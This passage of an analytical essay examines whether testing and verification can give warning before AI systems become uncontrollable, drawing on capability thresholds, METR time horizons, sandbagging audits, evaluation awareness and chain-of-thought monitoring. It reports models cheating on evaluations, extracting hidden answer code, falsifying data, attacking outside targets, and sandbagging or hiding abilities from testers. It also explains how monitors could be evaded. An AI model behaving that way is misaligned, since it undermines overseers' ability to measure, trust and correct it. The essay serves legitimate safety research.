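Any detector that always finishes is wrong about infinitely many cases, so a verifier of this kind must refuse infinitely many harmless programs. For current AI systems, the restriction would be much more severe than this result implies. People can prove very little about what a large neural network will do, and Fox calls our understanding of today's most advanced systems "pathetic". A regulator who demanded a proof of safety now would in effect ban these systems.

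Some people go too far in thinking that no advance in verification could change this. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, quotes the argument that if a system can behave in truly unexpected ways, "by definition you cannot verify that it is safe". But a system can behave unexpectedly within proven limits. For example, a chess program can surprise its programmers with every move, yet they may be able to prove that it will only make legal moves.

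The harder problem is to state the right limits. Fox quotes the philosopher Bertrand Russell's remark that "everything is vague to a degree you do not realize" until you try to make it precise. Alfonseca and colleagues could assume an explicit operation, *HarmHumans()*, but harmful actions in the real world aren't labelled as harmful. Even if engineers prove that a system will never send a command to the computer that controls a dam, the system might still persuade someone at the dam to open the floodgates.

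### Designs that can be checked

A one-sided verifier becomes more useful if builders design their systems to pass it. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, whom Fox also quotes, points out that people can decide what goes into the machines they build. Their task is not to control an intelligent machine that has been handed to them. "If that were the task, we would be toast," he says. Fox thinks that for certain designs and properties, such as letting people switch the system off, a formal proof may well be possible.

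CSER uses the same idea against Assumption 2, that a superintelligent machine can run any program. Engineers could in principle build a highly capable AI that does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing the ones they carry out.

This objection to the assumption is fair, but it doesn't describe the products companies sell. AI coding assistants write and run new programs because customers want them to. CSER accepts that complex systems may be unpredictable in practice and that this is a serious source of risk.

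Designers could make every run stop after a fixed number of steps. This gets rid of the halting problem, but it may leave a question that is just as hard. For example, a version of the Goldbach program could check only one even number above 2, supplied as its input, and open the floodgates if the conjecture fails for that number. Every run would stop, but an inspector would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture to know whether any number would open the gates. If the designers also limited the size of the numbers the program accepts, the question would be decidable, but answering it would require checking every even number up to the limit or finding a cleverer argument.

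Builders could also supply the proof themselves. Even a proof that takes years to find can be checked mechanically. The proof of *S(5)*, for example, is written for Coq, a program that checks every logical step. A contributor who uses the name mxdys released it in the spring of 2024, and others could confirm that it was correct without knowing who mxdys was or being as good at mathematics.

An inspector could similarly require a developer to submit a proof of safety along with its system. The inspector would need a reliable proof checker, but would not have to be cleverer than the developer or the system. Blanchard and colleagues note that people would still have to trust the checker's code. Haider adds that Löb's theorem implies a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness. An AI that acted only on what it could prove would therefore have trouble certifying a more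 powerful successor.

Russell's point is less comforting for an inspector who had no part in the design. A government examining another country's system, for example, can't choose a design that is easier to check. Developers may also have reasons to avoid such designs. Fox cites a suggested trade-off between the accuracy of a model's predictions and how well people can understand it, although he calls the relationship qualitative at best. If the trade-off is real, a company that insisted on checkable designs might lose to one that didn't.

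### The cost of finding hidden behaviour

An inspector with a finished neural network, no proof and a limited budget will usually start by testing it. Testing finds common faults but usually misses rare ones. If a model misbehaves on one input in a trillion, a million random tests have about a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the fault. A 50% chance would take about 700 billion tests. Random testing has almost no chance of finding a fault that only one particular 100-character message triggers.

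For some designs, reading the program is much more efficient than testing it. A decision tree, for example, puts an input through a series of yes-or-no questions to reach an answer. It may accept more inputs than anyone could ever test. But if it has only a thousand endpoints, an inspector can find any harmful answer by reading the answer at each endpoint and tracing the questions that lead to it.

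A large neural network offers no such list to read. In general, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can find certain kinds of hidden behaviour. Unlike undecidability, this limit applies to finite programs that always stop. It concerns behaviour that somebody has hidden deliberately, though, and doesn't imply that ordinary training will produce anything so hard to find. An inspector who has good reason to trust the people who trained a model therefore has less to worry about. (Whether a capable model might hide its abilities of its own accord is a separate question, and one for experiments.)

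All of this concerns a program that already exists. Before there is one, an observer has to forecast from plans and resources, and computability theory doesn't rule this out. In 2020 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson made such a forecast about busy beavers. He conjectured that *S(5)* was 47,176,870, because nobody had found a longer-running five-state machine in 30 years. He was right, although he couldn't settle the remaining machines. Brady had been wrong to think that nobody would ever prove the value. Forecasts about AI can be wrong too, and how far to trust them depends on how well people have been able to predict what later models can do from plans, chips and earlier models.

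## The case that testing models in stages can give warning

People who favour staged testing argue that dangerous abilities grow out of weaker ones that testers can measure. If a developer tests its models at regular intervals, and sets its warning threshold well below the level at which a model becomes dangerous, it should have time to act before a model reaches that level. Testers would be forecasting from a record of earlier cases, as Aaronson did with busy beavers, rather than proving what a model will do. Each new model and checkpoint adds to that record.

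A river gauge works in much the same way. If a town floods when the river reaches six metres, the authorities might order an evacuation at four. The margin depends on how fast the river can rise, how often someone reads the gauge, and how long it takes to evacuate the town.

### Setting the alarm level

Testers begin with a *threat model*, an account of how an AI model could cause a particular disaster. Suppose they fear that a model will copy itself onto other people's computers faster than anyone can delete it. To do that, it would have to break into computers, obtain computing power, install itself and avoid notice. For each of these precursor capabilities, the testers devise tasks, such as breaking into a mock company network, and set a capability threshold, the score at which the developer must act. The gap between the threshold and the level they think is dangerous is the safety margin.

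In the worst case, a model passes the threshold the day after a test. The margin then has to cover the wait for the next test, the time to run and interpret it, and the time to respond. As an invented example, suppose a company tests every two months, waits two weeks for results, and needs three months to put safeguards in place. The margin then has to cover five and a half months. If the ability doubles every four months, it will grow 2.6-fold in that time, so the threshold should be no higher than about 40% of the dangerous level. If it doubles every three months, the threshold should be below 30%.

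Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) describes precursors as "but for" skills, without which a model could not take the dangerous action. If a skill really is necessary, a test showing that a model lacks it rules out that action, however good the model is at other things. A test showing that the model has the skill proves much less, because the model may still lack several others it needs. Apollo proposes arranging precursors in zones that lead up to a "red line" of unacceptable risk. Developers would tell government AI safety institutes about a precursor as soon as they found it, before releasing the model, and the institutes would alert one another.

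The argument's weak point is that most precursors are necessary for only one route to disaster. A model that can't break into computers, for example, might persuade somebody to give it an account. A test for a precursor therefore gives no protection against a route that the threat model leaves out.

Much of the thinking behind company thresholds dates from 2023 and 2024. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, gave reasons for choosing particular thresholds, which he said companies had not yet done. (He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, a leading AI developer.) He uses "tripwire" to mean the first half of a commitment of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguards Y in place, and we will delay the model if necessary". He wanted each tripwire to be specific enough to test for and likely to matter fairly soon. He also wanted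 it to have a plausible threat model, very high potential damage, and safeguards difficult enough to need preparing in advance.

Four of Karnofsky's six candidate tripwires concern people using AI for weapons, persuasion or state hacking. The other two are faster discovery of software flaws and the automation of AI research itself, which is the most relevant to loss of control. A model would cross that last tripwire if it could do all the work of a top company's main research teams at similar cost, or if it greatly accelerated AI progress compared with 2022–2024. Karnofsky expected AI to automate its own research before research in most other fields, partly because AI experiments give quick feedback and developers have strong reasons to train for it. He mentioned planning, coordination and evading oversight only as possible further tripwires.

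Karnofsky's most useful idea is the "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For hacking, this might mean giving a model to experts from a middling state programme, who then try to break into consenting organisations that only the best intelligence services could normally penetrate. Such a test is slow and expensive, so testers would normally start with cheaper ones that any model capable of passing the limit eval would also pass. Failing a cheaper test is therefore good evidence that a model is not dangerous. A model that passes may still not be dangerous, but it needs a harder test. If it passes even the limit eval, it might still lack the dangerous ability, but no harder test is practical, so Karnofsky thinks developers should assume a strong possibility that it has the ability.

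The companies' current frameworks keep this structure, but some of their thresholds are still hard to apply. Anthropic's policy, for example, has a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that in November 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation organisation METR, read METR's new investigation of Anthropic and wrote that this threshold appeared to have "already been crossed". If she is right, outsiders learned that it had been crossed only afterwards.

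### METR's time horizon

To work out a safety margin in months, one needs a scale on which abilities grow at a fairly steady rate. The best-known candidate is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit, has been measuring since 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded. Each AI model then gets six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to task length. In simplified notation the curve is

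P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where *P* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *b* controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *b* is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete 80% of four-hour tasks and 9% of 160-hour tasks.

The 16 hours in a 16-hour horizon is the time a person would need for the task, and the model usually finishes much faster. METR's human testers come to each task without background knowledge, as a new contractor would, so a model with this horizon can't necessarily do whatever an experienced employee does in two days. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with a clear goal and a result that a computer can score. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

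The 50% mark is convenient for measurement, but danger might begin at a much lower success rate. An attacker who can try repeatedly may accept a 9% chance of success per attempt. If the attempts were independent, eight of them would give a better than even chance of at least one success. But METR's data suggest that repetition helps less than this. On tasks close to its horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

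### An illustrative lead time

Nobody knows what time horizon, if any, would make a system uncontrollable. Suppose it is 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. In spring 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Going from 16 to 160 hours is a tenfold increase, or about 3.3 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the lead time is about 13 months. METR's announcement of Time Horizon 1.1 (2026), its enlarged set of tasks, gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which would shorten the lead time to about 10 months. With METR's older estimate of seven months per doubling, the lead time would be nearly two years.

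The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. At four months per doubling, the lower figure leaves about 17 months and the upper one about 6. A government that needs a year to set up an inspection regime would have enough time only if the lower figure is right.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems to be much better established than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data while allowing for errors in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in completion times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to nearly five months of lead time if horizons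 double every four months. The reanalysis also couldn't rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which might bias the doubling time as well.

The doublings are also probably not all equal steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time a person needs to do it. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relationship is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. This gives some support to extrapolating from 16 hours, provided that the line continues beyond the tasks in the data.

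Forecasts from these trends have so far tended to be too cautious. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By 5 March, she had written in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this forecast already looked much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had been measured at about 12 hours, and it was released only two and a half months after a model with a horizon of about five hours.

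A related measure gave a worse surprise. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested what models can do without a chain of thought, the written reasoning that overseers can read. The best models could answer questions that take people about three minutes, and that length had doubled roughly every year since 2019. The paper's median forecast was that it could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put OpenAI's new model at probably 15 to 40 minutes. An overseer relying on the trend would have expected that, for several more years, models would need to write out their reasoning to answer questions that long.

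Forecasts can also err in the other direction. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, but predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once the training method behind the recent gains took up a large share of spending on computing power. The slowdown hadn't appeared by November 2026, and METR's study of Anthropic suggests faster progress there, if anything.

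### When models outgrow the tests

A test can't track a model's progress beyond the range it can measure. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR had few tasks that long, and Cotra notes that the human time for many of them was a guess. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Cheating also makes these measurements less reliable. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. In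 its June 2026 report on the model, METR said it did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement may well have been sound, but using the trend this way weakens the warning system. Tests are supposed to reveal when a model departs from the trend, and an evaluator who fills a gap in the measurements by assuming the trend held will miss a departure. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, though METR says OpenAI's review changed none of METR's conclusions.

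METR published a new version of its measurements on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that would take people about one working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

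These estimates change the illustrative lead time considerably:

| Estimated horizon | Doublings to 160 hours | Lead time at 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, low end (8.5 hours) | 4.2 | 17 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, high end (55 hours) | 1.5 | 6 months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure (11.3 hours) | 3.8 | 15 months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating left out (71 hours) | 1.2 | 5 months |
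| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success (over 270 hours) | none | none |
| GPT-6 Astra and others, November update (about 40 hours) | 2.0 | 8 months |

At the newer doubling time of 3.6 months, the last figure falls to about 7 months. Part of that time had already passed when METR published, because OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra eleven weeks earlier. By then OpenAI had also launched a newer model, on 17 November according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

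METR also added tasks that call for judgement, and models did much worse on them. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train models much more easily on work that a computer can check, such as code, than on work whose value becomes clear only months later.

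The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues that the charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. OpenAI's figures for its own staff's work give him some support. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Fitting a curve like METR's to these numbers gives a 50% horizon of a little under one hour in March and a little over two hours in October. The October horizon is less than a tenth of the one on METR's test, which is a working week.

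The two estimates differ less in growth rate than in level. On this rough calculation, the horizon for OpenAI's real tasks doubled about every five months, though Naam, who uses an 80% success rate instead, finds much slower growth. At the five-month rate, a two-hour horizon would reach 160 hours in about two and a half years, whereas METR's figures put 160 hours about seven months away. Which estimate is the better guide depends on the dangerous task. Breaking into a computer either works or doesn't, so METR's tidy tasks may represent it fairly well. A system that had to plan its own improvement over many months would need more of the judgement that current models lack.

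### OpenAI's cyber thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds for cybersecurity. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks. It is "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help.

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to its system card, this was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and it did so as a precaution. On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model, and two days later it began a limited release. The public version refuses advanced requests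 about cyberattacks.

A defender who took the February classification as a sign that a Critical model was coming had nearly seven months to prepare, for example by fixing old software. That is a reasonable lead time, and it came from having a threshold below Critical. The August announcement was more specific but came only 27 days before the release.

Both warnings came before customers could use GPT-6 Astra, which is the timing that matters for preventing criminal misuse. For a system that might escape control, the August warning would have been late, because the model already existed and people inside the company were using it. The warning would have to come from a training checkpoint or from an earlier, weaker model, as it did from GPT-5.3-Codex before GPT-6 Astra. Critical is also the highest level on OpenAI's scale, so there is no further threshold to warn of anything worse.

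In February and August, OpenAI acted because it could not rule out that a model had the relevant ability, much as Karnofsky recommended for cases where developers run out of hard tests. This reduces the risk of missing an ability but leads to more false alarms. The February classification may have been a false alarm, since it was precautionary and didn't establish that the model had the ability.

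### What a clean test proves

It is much easier to show that a model can do something than that it can't. *AI governance challenges part 1*, by the European think tank CFG, gives the example of testing whether a model can lie. A single lie in a hundred tests shows that it can. If it never lies, the testers know only that it didn't lie in those hundred situations, and slightly different wording might have produced another result.

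If testers choose trials at random from all the uses of a model, they can put a statistical limit on the failure rate they might have missed. When a model fails on a fraction *p* of all uses, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* random trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 trials, that chance is about 5%. So after 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, when no trial fails, the 95% limit is 3 divided by the number of trials.

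A rate of 0.1% still allows 1,000 failures in a million uses. Testers would need about three million trials without a failure to bring the limit down to one in a million. That limit may be good enough for a fault that people can fix afterwards. But if a single failure could mean permanent loss of control, a system that people use billions of times would still carry a good deal of risk after those trials.

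OpenAI reports a clean result of this kind for GPT-6 Astra. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it attacks targets outside its instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The difference is large, but a result of zero is less reassuring if there were few cases. If there were 100, the true rate could still be 3%.

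The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble real use. Users bring situations that the testers didn't think of, and some look for ways to make a model fail. A model that could recognise tests and deliberately underperform on them would also make the calculation meaningless.

Testers can learn more from the same number of trials by measuring how close the model came to failing. Jones and colleagues develop a method for this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce either a safe answer or a dangerous one. A request's *elicitation probability* is the chance that it produces the dangerous answer. Testers can often estimate this chance even when it is tiny, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in an answer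 gives the probability of the whole answer.

The method then tracks how the highest elicitation probabilities in the sample rise as the sample grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the riskiest of 10 requests has a one-in-100-million chance of producing dangerous instructions, the riskiest of 100 has a chance of one in 10,000, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of one in 100. The number of zeros in these odds halves with each tenfold increase in requests, from eight to four to two. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 requests will have a chance of one in 10, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in three. A tester who ran each of the 1,000 requests only once would probably see no dangerous answer and might declare the model safe.

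Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities rise predictably, so they could use small samples to forecast undesirable behaviour in samples up to a thousand times larger. The behaviours included helping users synthesise dangerous chemicals and choosing actions that would give the model more power. A company could make such a forecast during a small trial and fix the problem before offering the model to everyone.

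The method works only for behaviour that the testers have thought to specify, and only if later requests are of the same kind as those in the sample. A determined attacker's requests usually won't be. The method also forecasts only what the same model will do when many more people use it, so the testers have to start again with a new sample for the next model.

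## The objection that a capable system would hide its abilities

A model that recognised tests could mislead testers by behaving well only while people were watching, or by deliberately underperforming (*sandbagging*) so that an ability looked weaker than it was. Sandbagging threatens capability thresholds more directly, because a model that behaves well but shows its full abilities will still cross them.

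### The treacherous turn

The best-known version of the objection comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines that driverless vehicles and military robots cause fewer accidents as their software gets smarter, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a far more general system in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the outside world. It cooperates more reliably as its intelligence grows, so they let it out, with disastrous results. Bostrom calls the change in its behaviour the *treacherous turn*.

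His argument needs roughly these premises:

1. The system has goals that conflict with what its developers want.
2. It can tell that people are judging it, and that they may change it, confine it or switch it off if they dislike what they see.
3. While they can still do so, it achieves more of its goals by behaving well.
4. Once nobody can stop it, it achieves more by pursuing those goals openly.
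5. It is capable enough to work this out and act on it consistently.

If all five are true, the system will pass every test of its behaviour until it no longer needs to, so passing won't distinguish it from a safe system. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, gives another reason for the third premise. An agent too weak to take what it wants by force may do better by trading with others.

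The argument doesn't show that any system will have goals that give it a reason to hide its abilities, so it doesn't establish how likely a treacherous turn is. But testers can't assume that a dangerous system will try to protect itself. In one of Bostrom's variants, a system could accept being switched off if it expected its developers to build a successor with similar goals.

In another variant, the system has nothing to hide at first, so even a perfect lie detector would find nothing wrong. Its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, which it does by being useful and pleasant. Later it becomes intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

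### What a clean result is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of systems are dangerous and half of the dangerous ones hide it. Safe systems and dangerous systems that hide it pass a test 95% of the time, while openly dangerous systems pass 10% of the time.

| Type of system | Share before the test | Chance of passing | Share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90% | 95% | 94.2% |
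| Openly dangerous | 5% | 10% | 0.6% |
| Dangerous but concealing it | 5% | 95% | 5.2% |

Passing the test reduces the probability that a system is dangerous from 10% to about 6%. More tests of the same kind would soon rule out the openly dangerous systems, but the probability would never fall below about 5%. If concealing systems were more careful than safe ones and passed 99% of the time, a long run of passes would eventually raise the probability of danger.

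Catching a system trying to hide its abilities is strong evidence of danger, because safe systems have little reason to hide anything. Whether testing can give warning therefore depends on whether testers catch such attempts before systems become good at concealment.

### Concealment is also an ability

The main reply to Bostrom is that systems will gain the ability described in his fifth premise gradually. To hide an ability, a system must recognise that it is being tested, judge what result would look normal, and produce that result without giving itself away. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that frontier models already have many of the necessary skills. But the first systems to try hiding their abilities should do it badly, so there should be a period when people catch them.

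A system that escapes notice in 90% of its attempts to hide its abilities has only about a 0.5% chance of going unnoticed in all of 50 independent attempts. If it escapes notice in 99.9% of attempts, that chance rises to 95%. Testers can therefore expect to catch a system until its concealment becomes very reliable, but nobody knows how quickly a system might improve from 90% to 99.9%.

A system might judge that an attempt would probably fail and not make one, leaving developers nothing to catch. This would require an accurate view of its own limits, which a weak system might not have. Developers who do catch an attempt will normally train the model not to repeat it, and this may teach the model to recognise tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) raises this possibility about work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but increased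 the models' awareness of their situation. Some of the reduction may have come from that awareness.

Google DeepMind has used a form of the reply in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, to argue that its models could not yet scheme effectively. Outside reviewers objected in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that the argument assumed the company would oversee its internal AI systems at least as well as its human employees. They expected the oversight of AI to be weaker, because companies want to save time and people come to trust AI and can't keep up with everything it produces. AI systems may also help to write the software that later monitors them. The reviewers didn't show that DeepMind's models can scheme, but their objection matters to the reply because a model that hides its abilities badly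 can still go unnoticed if oversight is weak.

### Whether models recognise tests

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more recent test, in which models were placed in a simulated workspace and continued 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff's past work. GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

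Apollo found much higher rates of evaluation awareness when it spent three days testing a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. In 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, the model wrote that it might be in a test, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. GPT-6 Astra seldom misbehaved in these tests. In one simulated research task, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that these low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because the model showed so much evaluation awareness and the testing time was so short.

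OpenAI looked for a similar effect in its simulated coding tasks. Overall, GPT-6 Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks where neither model mentioned being in a test, it received about 57% fewer. So the improvement doesn't seem to depend on the model's stated awareness of being tested, though it might depend on awareness the model didn't state.

Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does, and researchers disagree about how much it matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews the evidence. In one study, adding or removing remarks about tests in the chain of thought changed how often models acted covertly. In another, similar changes had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight models. Models that mention tests tend to behave more safely, but this is only a correlation, and in some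 experiments the direction of the effect varied between models.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found a case where a model's awareness of being tested may have made it look more dangerous. It gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to be available by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, it attacked them in 2 of 500. GPT-6 Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and was sometimes right. If it attacked only when it correctly judged that nothing was real, the result exaggerates the danger, but UK AISI doesn't yet know whether it did. Models from other developers have wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking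 them.

Testers can at least find out which tests are easiest to recognise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures how well a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use and how recognisable each test is. A developer could then make the most obvious tests more realistic, or give their results less weight.

Much of the misbehaviour that testers see today is not well hidden. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic all tried to cheat on UK AISI's cybersecurity tests. This fits the idea of a period in which people catch systems misbehaving. But these models were trying to score higher than they deserved, and testers have a more obvious reason to investigate a surprisingly high score than the disappointing one a sandbagging model would produce.

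### An experiment in catching sandbaggers

A low score looks the same whether a model can't do a task or is deliberately underperforming, which is called sandbagging. To find out whether experts could tell the difference, Taylor and colleagues organised a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests unless their input contained a password. With the password, their scores had to rise by at least ten percentage points, to show that they still had the ability. The red team also gave several models harmless oddities, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

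In an easier trial game, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and raised no false alarms. It did much worse in the final game. During the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal workings, but it could not train the models. It classified only one of the five correctly. It put the chance that each harmless model was a sandbagger above 90%, and said it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was in fact a sandbagger.

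One false alarm involved a model called Yew, a copy of a small, harmless model that the blue team already had for comparison, with added layers that did nothing. Because Yew looked larger, the team expected it to be more capable and found its ordinary mistakes suspicious.

In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. It trained them on a single correct solution to a test question, supplied by a stronger model, and measured how much their scores rose. Cedar's rose so much that the team correctly identified it as a sandbagger. The team also correctly cleared one harmless model, but it wrongly cleared Oak, the other sandbagger, which it had suspected earlier. It classified two of the five models correctly, slightly fewer than expected from coin tosses. The team ran out of time to try the training method on the one test where Oak underperformed.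 The researchers later found that doing so would have raised Oak's score on that test by about 35 percentage points.

The training method was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on one example restored the full abilities of both sandbaggers, but training also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, in one case by ten percentage points on a difficult science test, so improvement alone didn't show that a model had been sandbagging. Removal may be enough to check a model against a capability threshold, because the developer needs to know how well the model can perform, whatever the reason for its earlier score. UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* explains that detection still matters because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

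Training also requires a correct solution to learn from, which is hard to provide for open-ended tasks and may not exist for a task nobody has ever done. Outside testers often don't have permission to train a model at all. It is unclear how well the password models represent a system that sandbags for reasons of its own. Such a system might resist training, or it might be easier to catch because it has to reason about when to underperform. The experiment had one blue team and ten models across both games, too few to give reliable error rates, but it shows that a serious attempt by specialists can fail.

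### Reading the chain of thought

Overseers may be able to catch a deceptive model while it is planning. In chain-of-thought monitoring, an automated system reads a model's written reasoning and flags suspicious passages so that people can investigate or block the action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this can work. Some tasks are too difficult for models to do without writing down their reasoning, and models often write it down even when they don't have to.

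The second reason is the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all frontier models. A transformer produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires a pass through a fixed series of layers. Within a pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. If a chain of reasoning has more steps than the layers can carry out in one pass, the model has to write intermediate results into the text and read them in later passes.

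Models caught misbehaving have written things as plain as "Let's hack" in their reasoning. A plan to deceive testers for months and then escape would probably need a lot of reasoning, so it should leave traces in what the model writes. Continuing to behave well might need very little reasoning, though, and Korbak and colleagues warn that harmless-looking text is not strong evidence of safety when a model could do the task without writing out its reasoning.

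"Chain of Thought Monitorability" calls the opportunity to monitor a model's written reasoning "fragile" because it depends on how developers currently build and train models. Training that rewards only correct answers may gradually make the reasoning less readable. If developers instead reward reasoning that looks good, the text may stop reflecting how the model reaches its answers. Even rewarding final answers that look good can affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. New designs could also let models do long reasoning in their internal states, leaving no text to monitor.

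The following year, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra acknowledged that the model's "monitorability has decreased" compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had measured this by asking a second model questions about what GPT-6 Astra did, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. When the second model saw only the chain of thought, it generally did worse than with GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because GPT-6 Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. It did better when it saw only actions, but usually worse when it saw everything.

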